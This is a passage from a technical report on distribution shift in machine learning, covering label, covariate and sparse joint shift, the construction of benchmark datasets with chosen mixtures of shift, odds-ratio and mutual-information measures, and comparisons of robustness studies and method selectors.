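| 3 (label shift) | 75% |
| 10 | 85% |

All four rows fit the unlabelled images perfectly. More detailed inputs do not solve the problem, since for any positive function g one can choose

h(x) = Q(x)/Σ P(x, y) g(y),

with the sum over the labels, and the resulting shift matches the target inputs exactly.

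He and colleagues recognized that their method for estimating the weights could return a covariate shift, with g equal to 1 everywhere. To prevent this, they let h take only a few values. On artificial data modelled on the hospital example, their method had an average loss of 0.626, compared with 0.765 for a model trained on the source alone and 0.600 for one trained on the target. Methods that assumed covariate shift or label shift did no better than the source model. However, h in these data had only two values, one for the rich and one for the poor, so the test shows how well the method can work when the restriction on h holds.

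Even under label shift alone, more than one target label distribution can fit the target inputs if the label has many more possible values than the input. Tasche gives an example in which the label is any real number and the input is either 1 or 2. Input 1 makes up about 16% of the source and 40% of the target. An extended version of the EM algorithm, run from three starting points, matched the 40% almost exactly each time but produced three clearly different label distributions.

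Researchers therefore add assumptions that rule out some of the candidates. One is generalized label shift, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues proposed. It requires some set of features Z, computed from the input, whose distribution within each label stays the same:

Q(Z|Y) = P(Z|Y).

In Waterbirds, Z could be the bird without its background. He and colleagues' definition also requires Z to retain all the information that the input contains about the label. Under that condition, generalized label shift is a special case of factorizable joint shift, and the correction formula for label shift still gives the right predictions even though P(X|Y) has changed. Tasche therefore suggests that searching for Z may be unnecessary and that one could run EM on the original inputs instead.

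Colored MNIST fails the second condition. The mix of digits within each label stays the same, but an image's colour gives information about the label that the digit does not.

Sparse joint shift can handle this case. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, give the example of a company that predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, more customers are leaving in some states and fewer in others, but customers from the same state who make the same choice look as they did before. In general, the label and a few features S may shift together in any way, as long as the remaining features R satisfy

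Q(R | S, Y) = P(R | S, Y).

A table of groups requires the same condition, with the recorded features S as the attribute. This condition allows the odds ratio to change, so it includes spurious correlations. On real datasets with natural shifts, Chen and colleagues estimated changes in a model's performance with up to 66% less error than standard methods.

In Colored MNIST, the shifted feature is the colour and the remaining one is the digit. Among images of one colour, the shift is then an ordinary label shift. In the test environment, 30% of the red images show a digit from 5 to 9. Such digits make up 75% of the images with label 1 and 25% of those with label 0, so the share of red images with label 1 must be

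(30% − 25%)/(75% − 25%) = 10%.

That is correct, and the calculation uses no test labels.

But this relies on knowing that the colour is what changed. The colour might instead still match the label 90% of the time, as in one of the training environments, while the meaning of the digits has changed. In the test environment, 30% of the images with a digit from 5 to 9 are red. The same calculation now gives (30% − 10%)/(90% − 10%) = 25% as the share of these images with label 1, down from 75%. Both explanations fit the unlabelled images exactly, but they lead to opposite predictions for a red 7. Chen and colleagues prove that the unlabelled data are enough to tell which explanation is right if the features that don't shift under either one differ enough between labels. This example has no such features, because it has only a digit and a colour, and each shifts under one of the explanations.

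## Building datasets with chosen mixtures of shifts

The three types of shift together can produce any positive two-by-two table of label and attribute, so a researcher can build a chosen mixture by calculating how many examples each group needs and drawing them from a larger dataset. Jiang and Teney released a tool that does this. The larger dataset must record a label and at least one attribute for every example, as CelebA does for celebrity photographs and CivilComments does for internet comments that may be toxic.

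### From degrees of shift to group sizes

The tool needs a dataset size n and three degrees of shift. For the bird photographs, the four groups would be:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | G₁ | G₃ |
| Landbird | G₂ | G₄ |

The degrees of spurious correlation, label shift and covariate shift are

d_sc = (G₁ + G₄)/n,

d_ls = (G₁ + G₃)/n,

d_cs = (G₁ + G₂)/n.

The first is the share of examples in which label and attribute agree, which is also the accuracy of a rule that predicts the label from the attribute alone. The second is the share of waterbirds, and the third is the share of water backgrounds. The test set always has four equal groups, so a degree of 0.5 means no shift.

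Together the three degrees count G₁ three times and every other group once, so their sum is (2G₁ + n)/n. Solving for G₁ and subtracting it from the other totals gives

G₁ = n(d_sc + d_ls + d_cs − 1)/2,

G₂ = n(1 + d_cs − d_sc − d_ls)/2,

G₃ = n(1 + d_ls − d_sc − d_cs)/2,

G₄ = n(1 + d_sc − d_ls − d_cs)/2.

Jiang and Teney illustrate this with eight coloured shapes and the degrees 3/8, 1/2 and 5/8. These add up to 1.5, so G₁ = 8 × 0.5/2 = 2, and the other groups have 3, 2 and 1 members. The Waterbirds training set has degrees of about 0.95, 0.23 and 0.26.

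The 720 datasets built from CelebA combine three sizes, from 200 to 1,000 images, with four pairs of label and attribute and 60 settings of the three degrees of shift. In half of the settings, one degree varies and the other two stay at 0.5. The other half are random mixtures of all three types. No setting was deliberately designed to mix exactly two types.

The choice of label and attribute matters, whether it pairs an open mouth with lipstick or black hair with being male, because group sizes do not determine how easily a model can detect an attribute. Jiang and Teney call this ease of detection the availability of the spurious feature. In their artificial data, the label and the attribute each produce a separate block of noisy numbers, and availability is the noise variance of the label's block divided by that of the attribute's. They varied it from 1 to 100. For photographs, they use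 a substitute based on how tightly images with the same attribute cluster, compared with images with the same label.

### Which mixtures are possible

Group sizes cannot be negative, which rules out many combinations of degrees. For instance, if every picture shows a waterbird and every background is water, the label and attribute agree in every picture, so d_sc must be 1.

Treat the three degrees as the coordinates of a point in a cube with sides of length 1. Putting all the examples in a single group gives one of four corners, (1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 0), with the degrees in the order d_sc, d_ls, d_cs. Every other dataset is a mixture of these four, so the possible points form the tetrahedron between them. The condition that a group cannot be negative cuts off one of the cube's other four corners, and each piece cut off has a volume of 1/6. The tetrahedron therefore fills

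1 − 4 × 1/6 = 1/3

of the cube. Two thirds of the conceivable combinations do not exist, however many images the source has.

For given shares of waterbirds and water backgrounds, the possible range is

|d_ls + d_cs − 1| ≤ d_sc ≤ 1 − |d_ls − d_cs|.

Given the proportions of each bird type and background in the Waterbirds training set, d_sc can only lie between about 0.51 and 0.97 however the birds and backgrounds are paired, so it can't reach 0.5, the value that is supposed to mean no spurious correlation.

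Small groups also limit which datasets can be built. A balanced dataset drawn without repeats from the Waterbirds training set could have at most 4 × 56 = 224 images, because only 56 of the training images show waterbirds on land. Jiang and Teney had a similar problem with MetaShift, a set of photos of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. Some groups were too small for the requested mixtures, so they built 129 datasets from it, compared with 180 from Colored MNIST by the same procedure.

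### Why the degree of spurious correlation depends on the other two

If label and attribute are independent, they agree in a share of

d_ls d_cs + (1 − d_ls)(1 − d_cs) = 1/2 + 2(d_ls − 1/2)(d_cs − 1/2)

of the examples. This equals 0.5 only when the labels or the attribute values are evenly split.

Suppose that 90% of 100 pictures show waterbirds and 90% have water backgrounds. If bird type and background are independent, the groups have 81, 9, 9 and 1 members, and d_sc is 0.82. A high d_sc therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the two are correlated. Asking the tool for d_sc = 0.5 with the same percentages gives groups of 65, 25, 25 and −15, and the last size is impossible.

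With less extreme shares, d_sc can be 0.5 even when bird type and background are correlated. If 70% of the birds are waterbirds and 70% of the backgrounds are water, d_sc = 0.5 means that 45% of the images show waterbirds on water, 25% waterbirds on land, 25% landbirds on water and 5% landbirds on land. Water then appears behind 64% of the waterbirds and 83% of the landbirds.

The problem affects the mixed datasets but not those in which Jiang and Teney varied the degree of only one shift, because in those at least one of the two shares is always 0.5. For random points spread evenly over the tetrahedron, d_sc is on the wrong side of 0.5 one time in eight. It is then above 0.5 although label and attribute are negatively associated, or below 0.5 although they are positively associated. One would expect about four such cases among 30 random mixtures.

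The three degrees together still determine all four group sizes, so a program that receives all three loses no information. But problems arise when someone interprets d_sc alone or compares its effect between datasets with different label and attribute shares.

### The odds ratio as an alternative

The odds ratio avoids this because, as Lin proves, any odds ratio can go with any label and attribute shares strictly between 0 and 1. To build the table, let p be the share of waterbirds, q the share of water backgrounds, ω the odds ratio and g the share of waterbirds on water. Then g solves

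g(1 − p − q + g) = ω(p − g)(q − g).

When p = q = 0.9, a dataset of 1,000 images needs groups of about 872, 28, 28 and 72 images for ω = 81, and groups of 810, 90, 90 and 10 for ω = 1.

Every possible two-by-two table is also a point in the tetrahedron. Tables with the same d_sc lie on a flat slice through it, while those with the same odds ratio lie on a curved surface, as *The Geometry of Statistical Models for Two-Way Contingency Tables* describes. Hasenclever and Scholz (2013), in *Comparing measures of association in 2x2 probability tables*, give coordinates that flatten these curved surfaces. One coordinate is half the logarithm of the odds ratio, and the other two describe how strongly the rows and columns have been reweighted. Any three real numbers give a valid table, so a tool that sampled these coordinates would never request a group of negative or zero size, whereas Jiang and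 Teney's equations allow groups of size zero.

### Entropy and mutual information

Yang and colleagues measure the shifts in existing datasets differently. For the imbalance of labels they use the entropy H(Y), a measure of how uncertain the label is, divided by its largest possible value:

H(Y)/log K,

where K is the number of labels. The result is 1 when all labels are equally common. They do the same for the attribute. These measures work for any number of classes, but they don't show which class is rare, and they hardly react to mild imbalance. A 60/40 split still scores 0.97.

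For spurious correlation they use normalized mutual information,

2 I(A; Y)/(H(Y) + H(A)),

where I(A; Y) is the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces the uncertainty about the label. It is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when each determines the other. Waterbirds scores 0.67. Yang and colleagues list its mutual information as 0.37 and its entropies as 0.78 and 0.82, which seems to give 0.46. But the first figure uses natural logarithms and the others use base 2. In base 2 the mutual information is 0.54, and the ratio is indeed 0.67.

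The benchmark also includes CXRMultisite, a set of chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia. The images were selected so that 90% of the pneumonia cases come from one source and 90% of the healthy patients from another. The odds ratio between pneumonia and source is therefore 81, but only about 1.7% of the patients have pneumonia. The table compares CXRMultisite with Waterbirds and three made-up datasets of 100 images, whose group sizes are listed in the order G₁, G₂, G₃, G₄.

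| Dataset | d_sc | d_sc if label and attribute were independent | Odds ratio | Normalized mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 5, 5, 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 81 | 0.53 |
| 85, 5, 5, 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 17 | 0.19 |
| 81, 9, 9, 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1 | 0 |
| CXRMultisite | 0.90 | 0.87 | 81 | 0.13 |
| Waterbirds | 0.95 | 0.63 | about 360 | 0.67 |

Three of these datasets have a d_sc of 0.90, although their correlations differ greatly. CXRMultisite and the first dataset have the same odds ratio, but mutual information is much lower in CXRMultisite. Hasenclever and Scholz prove that, among tables with the same odds ratio, mutual information is highest when both margins are evenly split and approaches zero as the margins become extreme.

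Mutual information and the odds ratio measure different things. In CXRMultisite, predicting the label from the X-ray's source is right 90% of the time, but calling every patient healthy is right 98% of the time. A model that minimizes average error therefore has little to gain from using the source, which is consistent with the low mutual information. If a researcher then balanced the labels to help the model find pneumonia, the source would predict the label correctly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant guess. Balancing the labels doesn't change the odds ratio, so the researcher could use it to anticipate this problem. The odds ratio is the better control for building mixtures, where the aim is to change one type of shift while holding the others constant.

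Yang and colleagues also record whether the test set contains any group that never occurs in training. It does in NICO++, which has photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as grass, rock or dim light. Yang and colleagues removed from the training data every combination of object and setting with fewer than 75 images. Their yes-or-no measure doesn't distinguish between one missing combination and a whole missing setting.

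### Different shifts on different attributes

Jiang and Teney's three types all act on the same label-attribute pair. In practice, one attribute may be correlated with the label while another takes values absent from the training data. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) build such cases by giving each attribute its own shift. They use the three kinds that Wiles and colleagues defined: spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen data shift.

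One of their five datasets for this is dSprites, a set of simple drawings. The label is the shape, and the attributes are the shape's colour, the background colour and the size, with three values each. To combine a spurious correlation with an unseen data shift, they make nearly all squares red, ellipses yellow and hearts blue in the training set, and use only orange and green backgrounds. The three sizes stay equally common. The test set has ten drawings for each of the 81 combinations of shape and attributes, including those with purple backgrounds.

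With three kinds of shift and three attributes, there are nine ways to create a single shift, 18 to create two and six to create three. That makes 33 training sets per dataset and 165 in all. The design shows what happens when a second or third shift is added to the first, but it does not vary the strength of each shift. Each training set with a spurious correlation contains 1% counterexamples, which is about two of the 227 training images in the version of CelebA used.

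In this design, low-data drift can also overlap with spurious correlation, which is meant to be a separate type. In the dSprites example, red shapes are rare and the mix of shapes among them is uneven. Unless the other colours have the same mix, colour and shape are correlated, though less strongly than in the spurious correlation case.

The controlled datasets do not include label shift as a separate type of shift. Jeon and colleagues classify the unequal numbers of each animal in iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, as low-data drift. Jiang and Teney would call this a label shift, because the animal is the label in iWildCam.

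Some of Jeon and colleagues' comparisons between shifts also involve different amounts of data. For Shapes3D, a dataset of simple rendered objects, the training set with a spurious correlation has 65 images and the one with low-data drift has 624. They therefore compare the difficulty of the shifts mainly on dSprites and CelebA, where the training sets are nearly equal in size.

### Two kinds of shift on one feature

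Another way to isolate the type of shift is to keep the dataset and the attribute the same. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this for graphs, networks of points and links such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. For each of 17 combinations of dataset and attribute, it has one split with covariate shift, one with concept shift and one with no shift.

GOOD creates its covariate split by sorting the graphs by an attribute and cutting the list into sections. If the attribute is size, training and testing use different ranges of sizes. This changes the data more than a new mix of familiar values would, and it often amounts to an unseen-attribute shift. In GOOD-Motif, an artificial dataset, each graph consists of a base joined to a small pattern, and the pattern alone determines the label. The bases are wheels, trees and ladders in training and paths in testing.

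For the concept split, they make the attribute correlate with the label at different rates. In GOOD-Motif, they generate graphs with these correlations. With real data, they select each graph with a probability that depends on its label and attribute. The selected graphs form one part of the split, and they repeat the procedure on the rest. When there are too many labels to set a rate for each, as with the 70 subjects in a network of scientific papers, they sort the labels into two classes, high and low. This also works for numerical labels, which Jiang and Teney's equations do not handle.

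Gui and colleagues define concept shift as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed, but found that they could not build one without also changing P(X). In GOOD-Motif, for example, the pattern in a graph determines its label, so tying the label to the graph's base also ties the pattern to the base. In one training environment, 99% of the graphs with a house pattern have a wheel as their base, so houses on wheels make up about 33% of the graphs. They make up 11% of the test set, where the three patterns and three bases are equally common and independent.

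But the problem goes further than Gui and colleagues say. A house on a wheel has the same label in both sets, so P(Y|X) has not changed. The probability of each label given the base has. In this report's terms, their concept shift is a spurious correlation, and in GOOD-Motif it is formally a covariate shift. The same follows for their other datasets if, as they assume, part of the input fully determines the label. To change P(Y|X) while keeping P(X) fixed, they would have needed to relabel graphs or use inputs that occur with more than one label.

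The covariate splits also assume that the chosen attribute is unrelated to the label. If larger molecules were more likely to block HIV, sorting them by size would also change the label frequencies. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that such features can be hard to separate in practice. The two kinds of split also differ in size. When the HIV dataset is split by the molecules' basic structure, the covariate split has 24,682 training graphs and the concept split has 15,209.

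### What the designs leave out

Only Jiang and Teney's tool can set label shift directly and vary the strength of all three types of shift on the same attribute. Only Jeon and colleagues' design gives several attributes different shifts at once. Only Gui and colleagues' design handles numerical labels and compares an unseen range of an attribute with a changed correlation involving the same attribute. None of the three deliberately combines label shift with unseen attribute values, although iWildCam has both because its test images come from new cameras.

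They also do not build correlations that appear only when two attributes are considered together, as in the earlier example, where waterbirds were mostly on water by day and on land by night. Jiang and Teney's equations could produce that pattern if a single yes-or-no attribute recorded whether a picture showed either water by day or land by night.

The restriction to two labels and two attribute values is hard to remove, because the degree d_sc depends on a rule for which labels and attribute values agree. With two of each, there are only two possible rules, and switching between them turns d_sc into 1 − d_sc. With ten digits and ten colours, there are more than three million ways to give each digit its own colour. Even once one of these is chosen, the share of agreeing examples fixes only one of the 81 numbers that describe how digits and colours are associated. A full extension would need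 all 81, for instance as the local odds ratios described in *Posterior Invariance of Multiplicative Contrasts under Margin Constraints in Contingency Tables*.

Building these mixtures also requires attributes that someone has recorded or that can be calculated from the data, such as the size of a molecule. Jeon and colleagues chose black hair, smiling and straight hair as the attributes in CelebA because these had enough images in every combination, not because they are the attributes most likely to shift in use. Controlling the recorded attributes also does not control the others. If a researcher raises the share of people wearing lipstick in CelebA, the share of women will probably rise too, so a result attributed to lipstick may be partly due to gender. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this problem for real photographs and include artificial datasets partly because these allow full control.

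When attributes are missing, Jiang and Teney estimate them by running the images through a pretrained network, clustering the resulting features within each class, and treating each cluster as an attribute value. The same equations then apply. But the clusters reflect whichever differences are most prominent in the network's features, which might be pose or lighting instead of background. The estimated degrees describe a shift in those clusters, and a different attribute may change when the model is used.

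## Whether the types behave differently in experiments

If covariate shift, label shift and spurious correlation are different problems, they should need different remedies, but large experiments have given conflicting results on whether they do. In 2023, Yang and colleagues concluded that existing methods help against some types of shift and not others. In 2025, Jeon and colleagues concluded that a method that helps with one type tends to help with the rest. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the teams measured and which methods they tried.

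### An early comparison of 19 methods

In 2021, Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets. They created one shift at a time and measured accuracy relative to a standard image network. Under spurious correlation, CycleGAN did best most consistently. This network learns to redraw an image with a different attribute value. If most squares in the training set are red, it can turn some of them blue to add examples of a rare group. Under low-data drift, where some attribute values are rare, the best method was pretraining, which means training the network first on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

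The best methods also depended on the dataset. Pretraining greatly improved accuracy on four datasets of simple objects, but it did not always help with tumour slides or wildlife photographs. With smaller training sets, standard image augmentation (cropping, recolouring and similar changes) did poorly, while pretraining and CycleGAN still performed well.

Wiles and colleagues did not test label shift separately, which limits what their experiments can show about the three types. They also oversampled rare attribute combinations when training their baseline networks, so the comparison shows what other methods add to rebalancing but not how well rebalancing itself works for each type. They concluded that nobody could pick the best method in advance from the dataset alone.

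### Balancing the classes

Yang and colleagues studied rebalancing directly. They trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, and assigned each dataset to its dominant type of shift. They also split each network into a representation, which turns the input into features, and a classifier, which turns the features into a label. They rebalanced the training data for one part at a time.

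Rebalancing the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 points under class imbalance, but did not raise it under attribute imbalance. Rebalancing the representation raised it by 1.1 points under attribute imbalance and slightly lowered it under the other two. Which part of the network to rebalance therefore seems to depend on the type of shift.

However, Yang and colleagues by default treated the attributes as unknown, which they consider the most realistic setting, so the methods could balance only the classes, not the groups. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the attribute is whether the text contains a negation, and about 7% of the examples do. The three classes are already equally common, so balancing them leaves negations just as rare.

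The results for individual datasets suggest that this matters a good deal. The table shows worst-group accuracy for ordinary training (ERM) and for CRT, a method that trains a network normally and then retrains only the classifier on balanced classes. The table omits the three datasets that test unseen attributes.

| Dataset | Shifts listed by Yang and colleagues | Rarest class | ERM | CRT | Change |
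|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 44% | 82.1 | 83.1 | +1.0 |
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 23% | 69.1 | 76.3 | +7.2 |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 15% | 57.6 | 69.6 | +12.0 |
| CXRMultisite | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 2% | 50.1 | 61.8 | +11.7 |
| MIMICNotes | Class imbalance | 10% | 80.4 | 83.4 | +3.0 |
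| CivilComments | Attribute and class imbalance | 18% | 63.2 | 67.8 | +4.6 |
| CheXpert | Attribute and class imbalance | 10% | 41.7 | 74.6 | +32.9 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 33% | 66.4 | 65.4 | −1.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 40% | 68.6 | 68.1 | −0.5 |

The three datasets with nearly even classes changed by at most one point, whether their shift was a spurious correlation or an attribute imbalance. All six datasets with a rare class gained at least three points. The gains therefore follow class imbalance more closely than they follow the named types. MetaShift, the only dataset with just a spurious correlation, gained almost nothing. The average for class imbalance also depends heavily on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset that gained several times as much as MIMICNotes or CivilComments.

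This fits the odds-ratio argument, since balancing the classes leaves the correlation between label and attribute as strong as before. In Waterbirds, balancing multiplies the odds of a waterbird by about 3.3 on every background, so the share of land-background pictures that show a waterbird rises from 1.6% to only 5%. The classifier becomes somewhat more likely to label a gull in a forest as a waterbird, which helps the worst group, but the background still predicts the label.

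Balancing the groups makes that chance 50%. When Yang and colleagues let reweighting use the attributes as well as the classes, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 71.9% to 86.9%. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of resampling rose from 74.1% to 87.4%. Some of the CelebA increase came from a more favourable way of selecting models, because ordinary training, which never uses the attributes, also rose from 57.6% to 62.6%.

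Whether a remedy helps or hurts can also depend on whether the attributes are known. The team retrained the last layer of a language model on balanced validation data from CivilComments, where the attributes are mentions of eight demographic identities. This lowered worst-group accuracy from 65.6% to 62.4% when the attributes were unknown and raised it from 66.2% to 69.7% when they were known.

Class balancing may not explain the whole difference, though. Yang and colleagues report only small overall improvements under attribute imbalance, even where attributes were available. The 1.1-point gain from rebalancing the representation is also not strong evidence of a separate remedy, because the accuracy of ordinary training on MultiNLI had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across three runs that differed only in random seed.

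### Why a later study found more agreement

Jeon and colleagues trained over 100,000 models to test 26 methods on 168 pairs of source and target data. Of these pairs, 165 had constructed shifts and three came from wildlife photographs, satellite images and tumour slides. They found that methods designed for one type of shift often helped with others too. Standard augmentation improved accuracy across all the types. A ResNet18 network trained from scratch averaged 62.4% over all the constructed shifts, and four kinds of augmentation averaged 69.8%.

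The studies differ in several ways that could produce opposite conclusions.

| | Yang and colleagues | Jeon and colleagues (constructed shifts) | Jiang and Teney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy on a balanced test set | Worst-group error |
| Training examples per dataset | 2,276 to 338,134 | 49 to 1,600 | 200 to 1,000 for images and text |
| Separate label shift | Yes | No | Yes |
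| Shifts act on | Whatever the dataset contains | Different attributes | The same attribute |

Average accuracy can hide differences between methods, so a study that uses it will tend to find methods more alike. On a test set with four equally large groups, a method with accuracies of 95%, 95%, 55% and 55% has the same 75% average as a method with 75% accuracy on every group. Jiang and Teney compared five methods on CelebA by both worst-group error and average error over groups. Choosing the best method for each dataset beat choosing at random by 8.5 points in worst-group error, but by only 2.8 points in average error.

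Worst-group accuracy also misses some errors. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. A diagnostic model, for example, could catch more sick patients in a neglected group but also raise more false alarms. The ranking of remedies therefore depends on which errors matter, even within one type of shift.

The choice of methods matters at least as much. Augmentation also improved accuracy when Jeon and colleagues trained on data without any shift, so it may succeed across the types largely because it improves the network in general. Only two of their 26 methods, GroupDRO and BPA, mainly rebalance the influence of different groups. Networks trained from scratch with these two methods averaged 63.3% and 60.0% accuracy, close to the plain network's 62.4%.

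The datasets also limited how much rebalancing could help. In the CelebA training sets with a spurious correlation, only about two images break the pattern, so giving them more weight cannot teach a network much about the variety in the missing groups. Because the constructed datasets have no separate label shift, the study did not test the condition in which Yang and colleagues found that rebalancing helped most.

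The two conclusions are therefore mostly compatible. Methods that improve a network's features overall can help with several types of shift. Rebalancing helps when it corrects the proportions that are actually skewed and the rare groups have enough examples to learn from.

The agreement that Jeon and colleagues found across shifts does not extend to every way of training. Whether a remedy helped depended on pretraining as well as on the shift. Three methods for removing bias averaged 64.7% when trained from scratch, slightly better than the plain network, but with pretraining they averaged 77.8%, below the plain network's 81.5%. The augmentation methods showed the opposite pattern on the three real-world datasets. They averaged 51.2% from scratch, against 53.9% for the plain network, and 68.3% with pretraining, against 61.6%.

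### What happens when shifts combine

Jeon and colleagues also tested combinations of two or three shifts, and on average accuracy tended to fall as the number of shifts grew. The exception was spurious correlation, which was the hardest single shift and harder even than low-data drift and unseen attribute values together. Adding either of these to it barely lowered accuracy, so the hardest shift largely determined how difficult the combination was.

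One reason may be that accuracy was already close to chance. Suppose a network trained on dSprites learns only that squares are red, ellipses yellow and hearts blue. On the balanced test set it is right one third of the time, no better than guessing. Rare or unfamiliar background colours cannot make this much worse, because the network uses only the colour of the object.

The strength of the shifts could also explain the result. Only 1% of the training examples broke the pattern, so it isn't surprising that spurious correlation dominates. A weaker spurious correlation might be easier to handle than a severe shortage of some attribute value, but Jeon and colleagues did not vary the strength of each shift.

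Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) varied the strength of a spurious correlation in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*. They built nine two-class problems from ImageNet and placed a coloured square at the edge of every training image. The colour matched the class in 52% to 80% of the images, where 50% would mean no correlation. At test time they kept the colour scheme, changed it, used new colours or removed the squares. They also tested on unfamiliar kinds of object. For example, a model trained to recognize flowers from orchids, poppies and roses might be tested on sunflowers and tulips.

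The models learned to use the colours even when the correlation was weak. Unfamiliar test images could reduce their reliance on the colours. Bissoto and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a model that cannot detect the features it has learned might rely more on the square. They also compared their findings with results on photographs of skin lesions, where the spurious features include rulers, ink marks and dark corners.

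The effects of two shifts do not simply add up. A model may rely less on the colour when the objects are unfamiliar without becoming more accurate, because those objects are also harder to recognize. For example, a misleading coloured square could influence the model less when the object is a tulip, but the model could still answer wrongly.

When several shifts act on the same attribute, their directions matter as well as their sizes. Suppose bird and background agree in 90% of 1,000 bird pictures. If 54% show waterbirds and 54% have water backgrounds, there are 50 waterbirds on land and 50 landbirds on water. If the share of waterbirds stays the same but only 46% of pictures have water backgrounds, there are 90 waterbirds on land and 10 landbirds on water. The backgrounds are equally far from an even split in both cases, but the smallest group is one-fifth as large in the second. Counting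 the shifts would not reveal this difference.

### Choosing a training method from the degrees of shift

The program that Jiang and Teney trained to pick a method, called the selector, addresses the problem that Wiles and colleagues had left open. It chooses among five methods:

- ERM is ordinary training.
- Oversampling repeats examples from the smaller groups.
- Undersampling discards examples from the larger groups.
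- GroupDRO, developed by Sagawa and colleagues, gives more weight to groups with larger errors during training.
- Logit adjustment pushes the model to separate small groups from the decision boundary by a wider margin.

The team ran all five methods on the datasets it had built from CelebA. The selector, a small neural network, learned to use a dataset's size, its three degrees of shift and the availability of the spurious feature to predict which methods would work. During training, a method counted as suitable if its worst-group error was within five percentage points of the lowest. The team trained the selector on 80% of the datasets and tested it on the rest.

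The table gives the average worst-group error on the test datasets, in percent. In these experiments, the team kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only a final layer on its features. One network was ResNet18 and the other was CLIP, which had learned from images with captions.

| Training method | ResNet18 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.8 | 49.1 |
| Logit adjustment | 53.1 | 41.4 |
| GroupDRO | 52.5 | 45.7 |
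| Oversampling | 52.4 | 45.8 |
| Undersampling | 49.8 | 41.6 |
| Learned choice for each dataset | 47.7 | 39.1 |
| Perfect choice for each dataset | 44.9 | 36.3 |

With ResNet18, the learned choice of method closed about 43% of the gap between a perfect choice and undersampling, the best fixed method. It picked a suitable method for 75% of the datasets. The comparison with undersampling is demanding because one can identify the best fixed method only by seeing the test results. Choosing a single method in advance, based on results from the other datasets, gave an error of 51.3%.

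To see what the selector had learned, Jiang and Teney trained a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, to imitate it. They drew four rules from the trees:

- For severe shifts in datasets that are not too small, use undersampling.
- For fairly large shifts in small datasets, use logit adjustment.
- GroupDRO is more useful when shifts are fairly large and there are enough examples.
- For mild shifts, use ERM or oversampling.

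These rules depend on the severity of the shifts and the amount of data, and none assigns a remedy to a single type of shift. Dataset size matters for undersampling because it cuts every group to the size of the smallest. If the smallest of four groups has 50 of 1,000 images, undersampling keeps 200 images. With the same proportions in a dataset of 200 images, it keeps 40. Undersampling removes the correlation in both cases, but 40 images may be too few to learn the task. Logit adjustment keeps all the images, which helps explain why the selector tends to choose it for small datasets.

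The type of shift still has some influence. When the team trained shallow trees directly on the results, the important quantities for ResNet18 were dataset size, the degree of label shift and availability. For CLIP, the degree of spurious correlation replaced dataset size. The degree of covariate shift, in the narrow sense of uneven attribute values, was not among them for either network. A shallow tree can use only a few quantities, however, so covariate shift could still matter in some cases. In a separate test on artificial data, removing any one of the measured properties made the selector less accurate.

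The four rules also lose some information. For the trees that imitate the selector, Jiang and Teney replaced each degree of shift with its distance from 0.5. This makes the two sets of bird pictures with smallest groups of 50 and 10 indistinguishable, although undersampling would keep 200 images from one and 40 from the other. These trees did about as well in their experiments as trees that used the original degrees, so such cases may have been uncommon among their datasets.

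How the factors combine matters more than any simple weighting of them. With ResNet18, a selector that only added up weighted factors had an error of 49.6%, barely better than always undersampling. A decision tree selector had an error of 48.1%, close to the neural network selector's 47.7%.

After being trained on CelebA datasets of up to 1,000 images, the selector chose a suitable method for about 80% of CelebA datasets with 2,000 or 3,000 images. It also helped on other image collections, though less. On MetaShift's cats and dogs, its error with ResNet18 was 39.0%, compared with 40.1% for undersampling. On OfficeHome, which has drawings and photographs of everyday objects, its error was 17.9%, compared with 18.2% for the single method chosen in advance and 14.8% for a perfect choice.

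Robustness also depends on more than choosing well among the five methods. When Jiang and Teney trained all of ResNet18 on CelebA instead of just a final layer, and added basic augmentation, the error with the learned choice of method fell from 47.7% to 34.8%. This drop is about six times the learned choice's advantage over undersampling with a fixed network.

### Pretraining and vision-language models

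Jeon and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about images, including GPT-4o, without training them on the source data. These models averaged about 82% on the datasets with constructed shifts but only 32% on the real-world ones. GPT-4o identified 52% of the wildlife photographs and 26% of the satellite images correctly. On tumour slides, where guessing would be right half the time, it scored 58%. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect, with the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, ranging from 49% to 86% on dSprites.

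These results are poor evidence about whether the types of shift differ, because a model that never sees the source data gives the same answers on the test set whichever shift the researchers built into the source. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

Training on the source data raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 5% to 91% on the wildlife photographs and from 51% to 95% on the tumour slides. But Jeon and colleagues report this comparison only for the three real-world datasets, where several shifts occur together in unknown proportions. The experiment therefore shows that the model could learn these tasks, but not which type of shift it handled well.

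Yang and colleagues provide more useful results here, because they varied a network's pretraining and then trained it on data with known imbalances. They compared a vision transformer pretrained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet with one pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs. With ordinary training on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 49.4% for the ImageNet model and 82.7% for the Instagram model. On CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, the figures were 40.4% and 52.5%.

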